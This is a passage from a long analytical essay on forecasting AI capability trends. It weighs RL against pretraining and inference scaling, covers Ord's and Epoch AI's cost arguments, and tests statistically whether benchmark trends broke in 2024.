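|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| 22 | 22 | 8 | 33 |
| 34 | 29 | 12 | 51 |

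Treating the spurt as the new trend produces a larger forecast error by month 34 than ignoring the new driver does (22 points too high versus 17 points too low).

The new driver causes both a level shift and a slope change. The level shift is the part of the spurt that exceeds the later 7-point rate, and it equals b times the natural logarithm of the factor by which RL's share grows. Going from 1% to 100% gives 2 × ln(100), or 9.2 points. If RL had taken five years instead of ten months to catch up, the level shift would have been just as large, but spread so thinly that it would have looked like an ordinary trend.

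This result depends on pretraining compute continuing to grow. OpenAI's log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so holding the pretraining term constant may be more realistic for that company. Growth during the spurt is then about 14 points a year, and afterwards RL alone adds 2 × 1.386, or 2.8 points a year, less than the original 4. Whether the trend ends up steeper or flatter than before therefore depends on whether the old driver, pretraining, keeps growing. If pretraining resumes, as it seems to have done at OpenAI in 2026, growth returns to about 7 points a year.

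The formula also adds RL compute on top of pretraining compute, but in practice a company has to fund both from the same budget. With these values, the best split of a fixed budget is 60% for pretraining and 40% for RL. Moving to that split from an RL share of 1% gives a jump of about 5.9 points instead of 9.2. The later slope doesn't change, because both inputs still grow fourfold a year.

Adding the two terms assumes that neither driver affects the returns to the other, which is probably wrong. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering a model's pretraining loss improved its performance after RL. In that case, b would rise as pretraining improves, and the later slope would be steeper than the formula implies. The formula also leaves out better algorithms, which Greenblatt credited with most of the progress in the two years before his essay. And it can't describe a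 driver starting from nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Even with better values for a and b, the trend since 2025 would be a poor test of the predicted slowdown. Epoch's index still rose by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, but pretraining recovered during those months.

### The S-shaped curves

The assumption most likely to fail over a long run is that every doubling of RL compute brings the same improvement. Pretraining developers could check this kind of assumption against scaling laws, but RL had nothing comparable until late 2025. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a scaling law for RL. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 of the problems, and every 100 steps they measured how often the model solved them.

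The pass rate followed an S-curve when they plotted it against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose the pass rate starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, M is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. At 2,000 GPU-hours, the model solves 40% of the problems. The next five doublings of compute add 6.7, 5.3, 3.6, 2.1 and 1.1 percentage points. A forecaster who expected 6.7 points from every doubling would predict 73% at 64,000 GPU-hours, but the curve gives 59%.

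Khatri and colleagues tested the curve's predictions by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extending it to 100,000. The later measurements fell close to the prediction. A similar test worked on Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, when they extended a fit from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

Some changes in method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. Calculating the model's output layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Allowing longer reasoning slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a method that looked better in a short run could end up worse in a long one. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of the RL compute.

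These ceilings apply to one model trained on one set of problems. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so some flattening is inevitable on a fixed set, and a developer can respond with harder problems or a better base model. The results are strong evidence that a single RL run has diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence that RL is near its limit as a driver of AI progress, especially since the larger model did so much better.

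The tests also extended the curve by a factor of only two or three in compute, while You's catch-up involves a factor of a thousand in a year. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a plain logarithmic law and finds that both fit the training data almost perfectly. The plateau appears only late in training, after most runs with limited compute have stopped. Extrapolations held up well to about twice the compute in mathematics but less well in coding and planning. The logarithmic formula is thus a reasonable approximation over the range that most developers have the compute to test, but they can't tell from the data where it will stop working. Greenblatt guessed that it would last for at least another factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute from o3.

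### How much a pass or fail can teach

Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives a more basic reason to expect poor returns. He calculates how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning can each give a model. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a pretraining step can reveal at most that much. Most tokens are fairly predictable once the model has learned from a lot of text, so Ord puts the figure for most of pretraining at about 3 bits.

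A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information per attempt. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, which Ord considers reasonable for models like o1, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. At a million tokens per attempt, which is plausible for tasks that take a person an hour or more, it is about three million times less. Ord's headline range for the difference is a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

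An essay on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast points out that the information per attempt is also far below its maximum of one bit for most of an RL run. A result carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the result is nearly always the expected failure and carries 0.08 bits on average.

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough check of Ord's range. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million graded answers. Each grade supplies at most one bit, so the total is at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. Its base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which at 3 bits each is 44 trillion bits. Per GPU-hour, RL supplied about 300,000 times less information than pretraining, well within Ord's range, but it still multiplied the model's AIME score by five.

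The amount of information is clearly a poor guide to the size of the gain. Ord grants that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth far more than others. Learning whether a proof worked is more useful to a model than learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He adds that developers could get more than one bit from an attempt by giving partial credit. The small total also fits the elicitation view, since a megabyte could hold little new mathematics but might be enough to select among habits of reasoning that the base model already had. It doesn't prove that view, because RL produced superhuman Go programs from games scored only as wins or losses.

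For a forecast, the more important question is whether the inefficiency stays constant. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute per bit, the formula above would contain b · ln(RL compute / 10,000). That lowers capability by a fixed amount and leaves the growth rate unchanged. RL would still add 14 points a year during the catch-up and 2.8 afterwards. (Ord has separately argued that RL compute yields less than longer answers do, though Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) calls the data on RL scaling thin.)

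The growth rate falls if attempts keep getting longer, as they did throughout R1-Zero's training. Suppose the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far. Doubling the number of attempts then takes four times the compute but only doubles the information. If capability depends on the logarithm of the information, b falls from 2 to 1. Growth during the spurt falls from 18 points a year to 11, and growth after the catch-up falls from 7 to 5.5.

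## What longer answers buy and what they cost

Developers can use inference compute for the longer reasoning that RL encourages, for many attempts at the same problem, or for agents that act over many steps.

Longer reasoning lets a model try an approach, check it and start again. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the user also waits longer.

Separate attempts can run at the same time. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.9^n, or 65% for ten attempts and over 99.9% for a hundred. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that misreads a problem tends to misread it repeatedly. Extra attempts also help only if something can pick out the correct one, as a test suite can for code. Without a checker, a developer can take the most common answer, but at a 10% success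 rate that answer may well be wrong.

An agent takes an action, such as running a program, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Its costs can grow faster than the number of steps because it rereads everything so far at each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the agent reads a total of 110,000 tokens over 10 steps and about 10 million over 100. Providers offset some of this cost by charging less for cached text, which is kept in memory from the previous step, so token counts alone are a poor guide to cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the costs of a coding agent at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, cached text made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the bill, while the agent's own output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the bill.

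### The usual shape of the gain

In many tests, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. Ord notes that a hundredfold increase often takes a model from about 20% to 80% on reasoning benchmarks. That is about 30 points for each tenfold increase, or 9 for each doubling. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens therefore adds as many points as going from 50,000 to 100,000, although the second increase takes fifty times as many extra tokens.

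The line can't stay straight, because no score exceeds 100%, and some models level off well before that. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this flattening as typical. The benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported these results at five settings of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Total cost |
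|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

The successive gains are 21, 16, 4.5 and 3.4 points. The settings are not equal multiples of tokens, so these gains show the flattening but can't confirm that the relationship is logarithmic. The run with the best score also cost the least, presumably because the model needs fewer moves when it reasons more about each one. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 35.2%, better than at low effort, so more reasoning doesn't always raise the score. ARC Prize also ran the model with different software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The model then scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, so extra effort made very little difference.

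How much extra effort helps also depends on the task. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the agent fixed one software fault 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort, and maximum effort did no better. On most of the five tasks, the agent nearly always succeeded at every effort setting. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that repeated attempts helped broadly, while the value of a larger token budget varied by benchmark.

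### Ord's comparison at equal length

When a reasoning model beats an ordinary one, it has had more training and has also written a longer answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the effects of the two. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point.

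He plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the number of tokens it wrote and got a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis. He placed the older model on the same graph at its own answer length, and it fell slightly below the line. He calls this vertical gap the RL boost, meaning the improvement from training at equal answer length. The rest of the improvement came from longer answers, which were up to 30 times as long on MATH.

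| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data and credited about half of the gain to RL. They treated Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched off as a measure of training alone. Ord objects that even then the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so part of the gain they credited to RL came from longer answers. He also points out that if Sonnet 3.7 started from a better base model than he assumed, the true RL boost is even smaller.

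His shares are useful for working out costs, because a company pays for the RL boost once but pays for long answers on every use. They are less reliable for showing what caused the improvement, because the older model could not have used 30 times as many tokens productively, and RL taught its successor to do so. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, from a time when developers spent very little on RL.

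### A hundredfold and a ten-thousandfold

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (also October 2025), Ord estimates the gains from more RL using two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the AIME score against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI removed their numbers, but Ord reads each as spanning a factor of about 100. Over that span, the score rises from about 20% to 80% with inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with RL compute.

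That makes 30 points per tenfold increase in inference compute and 16.5 per tenfold increase in RL compute, which Ord treats as two to one. If the inference slope is k times the RL slope, then matching an F-fold rise in inference compute takes

F^k times more RL compute.

If F is 100 and k is 2, matching 100 times more inference takes 100 squared, or 10,000, times more RL. By the same rule, ten times more RL has the same effect as about 3.2 times more inference, the square root of 10.

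Because k is an exponent, small errors in reading the graphs change the answer a lot. The percentages Ord quotes give a k of 1.82, which lowers the answer from 10,000 to about 4,300. A k of 1.5 would give 1,000.

Ord checked the ratio against later models. A graph from the launch of o3 shows the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the earlier slope. OpenAI's charts also show that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had ten times as much RL. o3 likewise needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, but this is not an independent check because Ord doesn't know how much RL GPT-5 received. He says only that the result would fit another tenfold increase.

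Ord then compares RL with pretraining, the old driver of progress. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He cites estimates by Jones and by Epoch AI that matching such a step through inference takes about 1,000 times more compute. Squaring that gives 1,000,000 times more RL compute for a gain the size of one GPT generation.

The early part of that increase added little to total training compute. In Ord's illustration, going from o1 to o3 raised the total from 1.01 times the pretraining amount to 1.1 times, about 9% more, for a gain that would otherwise have tripled the cost of every answer. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached parity between RL and pretraining compute in July 2025. From parity, the next tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 times the pretraining amount to 11 times, a 5.5-fold increase, and each tenfold increase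 after that multiplies the total by nearly ten. Ord estimated that companies had already scaled RL up by about 1,000,000 times while at most doubling the cost of training. Scaling it up by another factor of 1,000,000 would multiply the total cost by about that much, which he considers infeasible.

He thought a further tenfold increase in RL compute could bring one more jump, but that RL scaling would no longer be cheap after that. Only inference compute would be left to scale, and he said "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence."

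That conclusion depends on pretraining staying stalled, but at OpenAI log-perplexity began to fall again about four months later. This does not undermine the narrower claim in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), a non-peer-reviewed preprint of the same analysis, that most future gains from RL will need continued growth in the number of reasoning tokens.

### The replies

Epoch AI replied in February 2026. It agreed that RL enables models to do new tasks largely by letting them use longer outputs, and that inference is often the more efficient thing to scale when a model can solve the task at all. It disputed how long the cost lasts and how much the RL graphs can prove.

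In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result. GPT-5.2 charged more per token, so the total cost fell only by a factor of three over eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given result generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $500 two years later. Costs fall because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and hardware improves. Epoch AI adds that the decline could slow, and that benchmarks may exaggerate it because small models that imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

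This is a good answer to the claim that the burden persists for any given task, but it doesn't show that the next record will be cheaper than the last. The cost of new records is the part of Ord's argument that matters most for the frontier.

The objection to the RL data is stronger. The axes have no numbers, and the slopes rest on a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one experiment that Epoch AI cites, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of an older one. If OpenAI achieved the same improvement without lowering the inference slope, k would fall from 2 to 1, and 100 times more RL would match 100 times more inference. The experiment used far less compute than o1 did, so this is a possibility that hasn't been measured at frontier scale.

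In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a rise in the cost of running a model isn't necessarily inference scaling, because the model may be doing bigger jobs that would also cost more if people did them. The relevant measure is the model's cost as a share of the human cost.

Suppose an engineer charges $120 an hour and a model completes a two-hour task for $12, or 5% of the human price. If its successor completes an eight-hour task for $48, the cost has quadrupled but is still 5% of the human price, and developers can repeat that indefinitely. If the successor needs $480, the share rises to 50%, and another tenfold rise in that share would make the model five times as expensive as the engineer. Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 was mostly of the cheaper kind, but he invented the curves he draws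 to illustrate the distinction.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord had tried to measure almost the same thing. He took a METR chart of time horizon against spending and divided each model's cost by the number of hours the task would take a person. At their cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for a person. Near their limits, they cost far more. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. o3 reached $350 an hour.

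Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which is evidence against Greenblatt's suspicion. But the chart covers few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date. He also suspects that METR's provisional prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. The evidence is too weak to show how much of the 2025 trend came from a rising share of human cost.

Others held that RL improves models even when answers stay the same length. Ord reports that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks told him RL makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You, who calculated when RL compute would catch up with the total, saw the growth in token budgets as a one-off and expected further gains to come from RL itself. Some newer results are consistent with this view. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol used about 15,000 output tokens per task on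 its index, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5, and that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 while using fewer tokens. But OpenAI's pretraining had resumed by then, so RL may not be the cause.

Inference compute also has limits as a substitute for training compute. Longer answers improve a model's performance only until it plateaus, and more training can raise that plateau. Epoch AI notes that RL has made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference. Ord's exchange rate does not apply to those tasks, because no increase in inference compute would match the effect of the training.

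Ord has conceded that his line about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence came across more strongly than he intended, and that RL's poor information per token can't by itself explain the shallow slope. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026), he says that RL probably had room to grow by another factor of ten before matching pretraining, and by a further factor of ten after that. He claims that growth in compute will help less than before, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027. He still thinks most of RL's benefit comes through longer and more expensive answers.

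### Why spending can hide in a score trend

A training run that costs $100 million adds 10 cents to the cost of each task if customers use the model for a billion tasks, and 1 cent if they use it for ten billion. Reasoning that costs $1 per task still costs $1 per task no matter how many customers there are. A company can recover a large training bill by finding more users, but to recover a large inference bill it has to charge more per task.

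A graph of the best score against the date omits spending per task. Suppose better models add 5 points a year at a constant cost per task, every tenfold increase in spending per task adds another 10 points, and developers raise that spending tenfold each year. The graph would show a gain of 15 points a year, but not that 10 of those points came from higher spending.

| Year | Best score | Cost per task at the best score | Score for $1 per task | Cost of scoring 55 |
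|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | $1 | 40 | $32 |
| 1 | 55 | $10 | 45 | $10 |
| 2 | 70 | $100 | 50 | $3.20 |
| 3 | 85 | $1,000 | 55 | $1 |

The best score rises by a constant 15 points a year, and two-thirds of that rise comes from increased spending. If nobody will pay more than $1,000 per task, the score in year 4 will be 90 instead of the 100 that the trend implies, even though the models keep improving at the same rate. The last column falls by a factor of about three every year, so the price of a fixed capability can drop sharply while the frontier gets ten times more expensive.

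*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at constant cost, using the models that offered the best score for their price. After this adjustment, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast. Progress was only about 15% slower on AIME and about 19% slower on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, though the SWE-bench estimate uses just 13 data points. They suggest that mathematics and coding gained more from RL, which improves a model without directly lengthening its answers. If so, the share of progress that comes from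 higher spending differs a lot between benchmarks, and a correction from one can't be applied to another.

More recent estimates of how fast prices are falling differ. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the listed price per token, adjusted for the model's capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the price per completed task.

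Much of this gap arises because Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas the 13-fold figure follows the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance. Prices fall much faster for a buyer who switches to the best bargain every few months than they do on the average price list. Zhu's per-task figures cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, and Zhu calculated them by assuming that each model used as many tokens in earlier months as in mid-2026. As Zhu says, these figures can't be used to test the steeper estimate.

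METR's time horizon is particularly likely to hide increases in spending, because METR gives a model enough compute for its performance to level off, whatever the cost. Ord expects horizons to keep rising partly for this reason. METR (2026) acknowledges the general problem in a note on metrics, writing that a measure of ability has to account for extra spending if that spending brings high returns.

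METR has since proposed an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes the first test, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, a figure METR calls very uncertain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved none. The test left out models released after Opus 4.8, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

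A forecaster who has the cost data can extrapolate two trends, the score at a fixed budget and the budget itself. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that newer models lead older ones by more when they have a lot of compute, so a low fixed budget can understate progress. It recommends comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range.

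## Whether the measured trend broke in 2024

Capability graphs have few points and noisy scores, so almost all of them look bent somewhere. To claim that a trend broke, a forecaster has to show that a bent line fits the scores better than a straight one by more than chance would produce.

She starts with a straight line, measures how far each score lies from it, squares the distances and adds them up. She then does the same for a hinge, a line that changes slope at one date. The hinge can't do worse, because a hinge with two equal slopes is just the straight line. Two standard formulas, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, therefore charge for every extra quantity that a fit has to estimate:

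AIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln(n)

Here n is the number of scores, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of estimated quantities. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. A straight line has k = 2, for its starting height and slope. A hinge has k = 4, because it adds a second slope and the date of the bend. With 17 scores, the two extra quantities add 4 points to the hinge's AIC and 5.7 to its BIC.

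A tougher test is to fit each curve to only the early scores and check how well it predicts the later ones. A curve that overfits noise in the early scores will predict those later scores badly.

### A hinge in April 2024

Epoch AI studied the 17 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 that set a record on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It tested 5,000 possible dates for a change in the trend's slope, and 8 April 2024 fit the data best. The record score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

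The hinge cut the squared error from about 237 to 138, which was enough to outweigh the AIC and BIC penalties for added complexity. AIC fell from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch converts the BIC difference into odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of the hinge. Someone who began at 3 to 1 against a break should end at only roughly 2 to 1 in favour.

AIC and BIC probably also penalize the search for a break date too lightly, because trying 5,000 dates creates more opportunities for a chance fit than estimating one ordinary parameter does. If the search is counted as one more parameter, the hinge's BIC rises to 49.8, barely better than the straight line's 50.4. Epoch also resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, and the hinge scored better than the straight line on AIC in 90% of the resamples and on BIC in about 80%. Epoch's 90% interval for the speed-up is a factor of 1.3 to 3.1.

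### Predicting scores held back

In April 2026, Epoch AI used the tougher test on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indexes, one built from mathematics benchmarks and the other from the coding test WeirdML V2. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the first few models, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process.

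On the first three metrics, the best predictions came from two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch concluded that it couldn't determine a growth rate. That uncertainty matters little for forecasts six months ahead but a great deal for forecasts several years ahead, because some of those curves keep getting steeper, while the straight lines don't.

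The winning pair of lines also used more information than the other curves, which used only dates. For that pair, Epoch supplied labels identifying the reasoning models, a distinction that people drew only once such models had appeared.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line predicted it best. But its data cover only about a year of models before the reasoning era, so a real break could easily have gone undetected.

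The September 2026 update, which estimated growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models, also allows an estimate of the jump. On 12 September 2024, when o1-preview and o1-mini came out, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and its line for other models was at about 132.6. That 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of growth at the slower rate.

### METR's doubling times

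Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, but the size and date of the change depend on who fits the data and when. METR's original report estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised estimates for 2026, says the report also noted a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every 3 to 5months, but based this on only six data points. The post puts the new rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 110 days. Part of the difference may come from changes to the task suite, because METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

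In August 2025, Greenblatt gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By those figures, growth was only 14% faster in 2024 than before and another 37% faster in 2025, so most of the speed-up came after the first reasoning models arrived. Epoch published a breakpoint for METR's data with its study of the 17 records. It falls in October 2024 and gives a speed-up of 40%.

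The individual horizons fit that later date fairly well. A November 2023 update of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 29.6 minutes. Neither was a reasoning model, and the implied doubling time between them is 196 days, close to the historical rate. Between that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 289 minutes in November 2025, the implied doubling time is 121 days. But these figures depend on the choice of endpoints, and the interval for the 289-minute estimate runs from under two hours to over twenty.

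Repeatedly removing a random fifth of the models and re-estimating when the time-horizon trend broke gives an earlier date. The median estimate is late April 2024, and half of the estimates fall between February and May. Two reasonable analyses of the same measure therefore differ by about six months, which is longer than the gap between Epoch's April date and the release of o1-preview.

### What the old rate would have predicted

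The table compares later record scores on Epoch's index with two hypothetical forecasts from May 2024. Both start from GPT-4o's score of 128.8, and one adds 8 points a year while the other adds 15. The last score in the table is the most recent record, the 167 that Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Date | Record-holder | At 8 a year | At 15 a year | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
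| December 2024 | o1 | 133.6 | 137.8 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 138.7 | 147.3 | 150.0 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 142.7 | 154.8 | 156.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 145.4 | 159.9 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 147.3 | 163.4 | 167 |

Her forecast is about 20 points too low, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam passes on a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, she would be off by four doublings and would expect a time horizon one-sixteenth as long as the benchmark suggests.

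Nearly half of the error had appeared by December 2024, within seven months of her forecast, and the rest built up over the following 21 months. This looks like a jump followed by a faster rate, as in Epoch's two lines.

She would have needed some luck even to choose 8 points a year. The record had risen by only 2.6 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Extending that rate gives about 134 for September 2026, 33 points too low. The 8-point rate comes from including models back to 2021, whose scores are very uncertain.

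Extrapolation did much better after the break. Epoch fitted its September 2026 line to records up to June. Extended to 3 September, the line gives 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8, and GPT-6 Astra's 167 falls within that interval. But three months is a short test, and forecasters had to accept that the older line had failed before they could use this one.

### Did reasoning models cause the break?

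Epoch's best estimate puts the break in the trend five months before the release of o1-preview. The 90% interval, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, also ends before the release. Taken at face value, these dates rule out the most popular explanation, that the break began with o1-preview.

But a hinge's two lines must meet, so if o1 lifted scores abruptly, the hinge would have to steepen before September to reach the higher scores after it. Epoch's study compares the hinge only with a single line, but its table of scores allows other comparisons. The fits below all use the same 17 records. The September fits take their break date from the release of o1-preview, so they have one fewer quantity to estimate.

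| Fit | k | Squared error | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 237 | 48.8 |
| Hinge on 8 April 2024 | 4 | 138 | 43.6 |
| Hinge on 12 September 2024 | 3 | 159 | 44.0 |
| Two unconnected lines, divided at 12 September 2024 | 4 | 133 | 43.0 |

All three models with a break fit the data better than the straight line, but their fits are too similar to pick a best one. The data therefore favour some change in 2024 but don't show whether it was a bend in April or a jump in September. With unconnected lines, the jump is 4.7 points and the two slopes are 8.3 and 13.5 points a year.

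One of the 17 records also appears to have the wrong date. The study lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024. Epoch's later table lists the May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, so the study seems to have paired the September version's score with the May version's date. Replacing this point with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would otherwise have held the record that June, moves the best hinge only to about the start of May. The unconnected lines' advantage over the hinge then grows slightly, with a squared error of 128 against 141.

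Progress among non-reasoning models is a bigger problem for the reasoning explanation than the date is. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, and GPT-4.5, also a non-reasoning model, scored 137.6 a year later. That 11-point rise is nearly double the 6 points a year that Epoch reports for non-reasoning models.

GPT-4 accounts for the discrepancy. It held the record from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points almost a year later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a record run. The slope of 6 points a year therefore averages a flat year and a fast one. Without GPT-4, the line through the non-reasoning record-holders rises by 10.8 points a year, much closer to the 14 points a year for reasoning models.

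From February 2024 to February 2025, the overall record rose by 16 points, to o1's 142.7. The record among non-reasoning models rose by 11, so only about 5 of the 16 points required a reasoning model. Without GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, the non-reasoning record would still have risen by 9.

### Other explanations

Epoch's extended data don't support the idea that GPT-4 created the whole break by arriving early. An early GPT-4 could have made its successors seem slow until they caught up with the old trend, and the catching up would have looked like acceleration. But dropping GPT-4 from the 17 records still leaves slopes of 8.3 points a year before the April date and 16.0 after it, and the hinge then cuts the squared error by half instead of by 42%. GPT-4 does exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of model.

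More frequent releases could also distort the measured trend. A company that ships an improvement in three parts sets three records where it would once have set one, which gives the later period more weight in the fit. To check this, Epoch repeated its April 2026 analysis with daily values and with only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its main conclusions held. A smaller bias could remain, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the model's true ability.

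RL without long reasoning is harder to rule out as an explanation. A developer can reward code that passes its tests without teaching the model to write thousands of tokens before it answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fit this explanation. Between its June and October 2024 versions, it gained 4.3 points on Epoch's index, and its METR horizon grew from 18.7 to 29.6 minutes. o1-preview, released in between, had a horizon of 22.2 minutes. The confidence intervals for these horizons overlap heavily, but long reasoning wasn't the only way to make progress on software tasks that autumn. Epoch also warns that its "reasoning" label combines heavier RL, longer answers and written reasoning, which arrived within a few months of one another.

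Better training data would likewise help models that don't reason at length. Microsoft built its small Phi models around filtered and synthetic text. On Epoch's index, its 14-billion-parameter model scored 121.0 in April 2024, and Phi-4, the same size, scored 131.0 in December. The 10-point gain came without a larger model or long reasoning, which suggests that better data helped, although the uncertainty intervals are wide and Microsoft changed more than the data.

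Data improvements spread across the industry, however, so they should have raised every company's rate. But nostalgebraist found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, not Anthropic's. This finding favours reasoning as the explanation for the frontier's faster rate after September. It fits less well with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's quick gains, though those may have been too brief to change Anthropic's trend.

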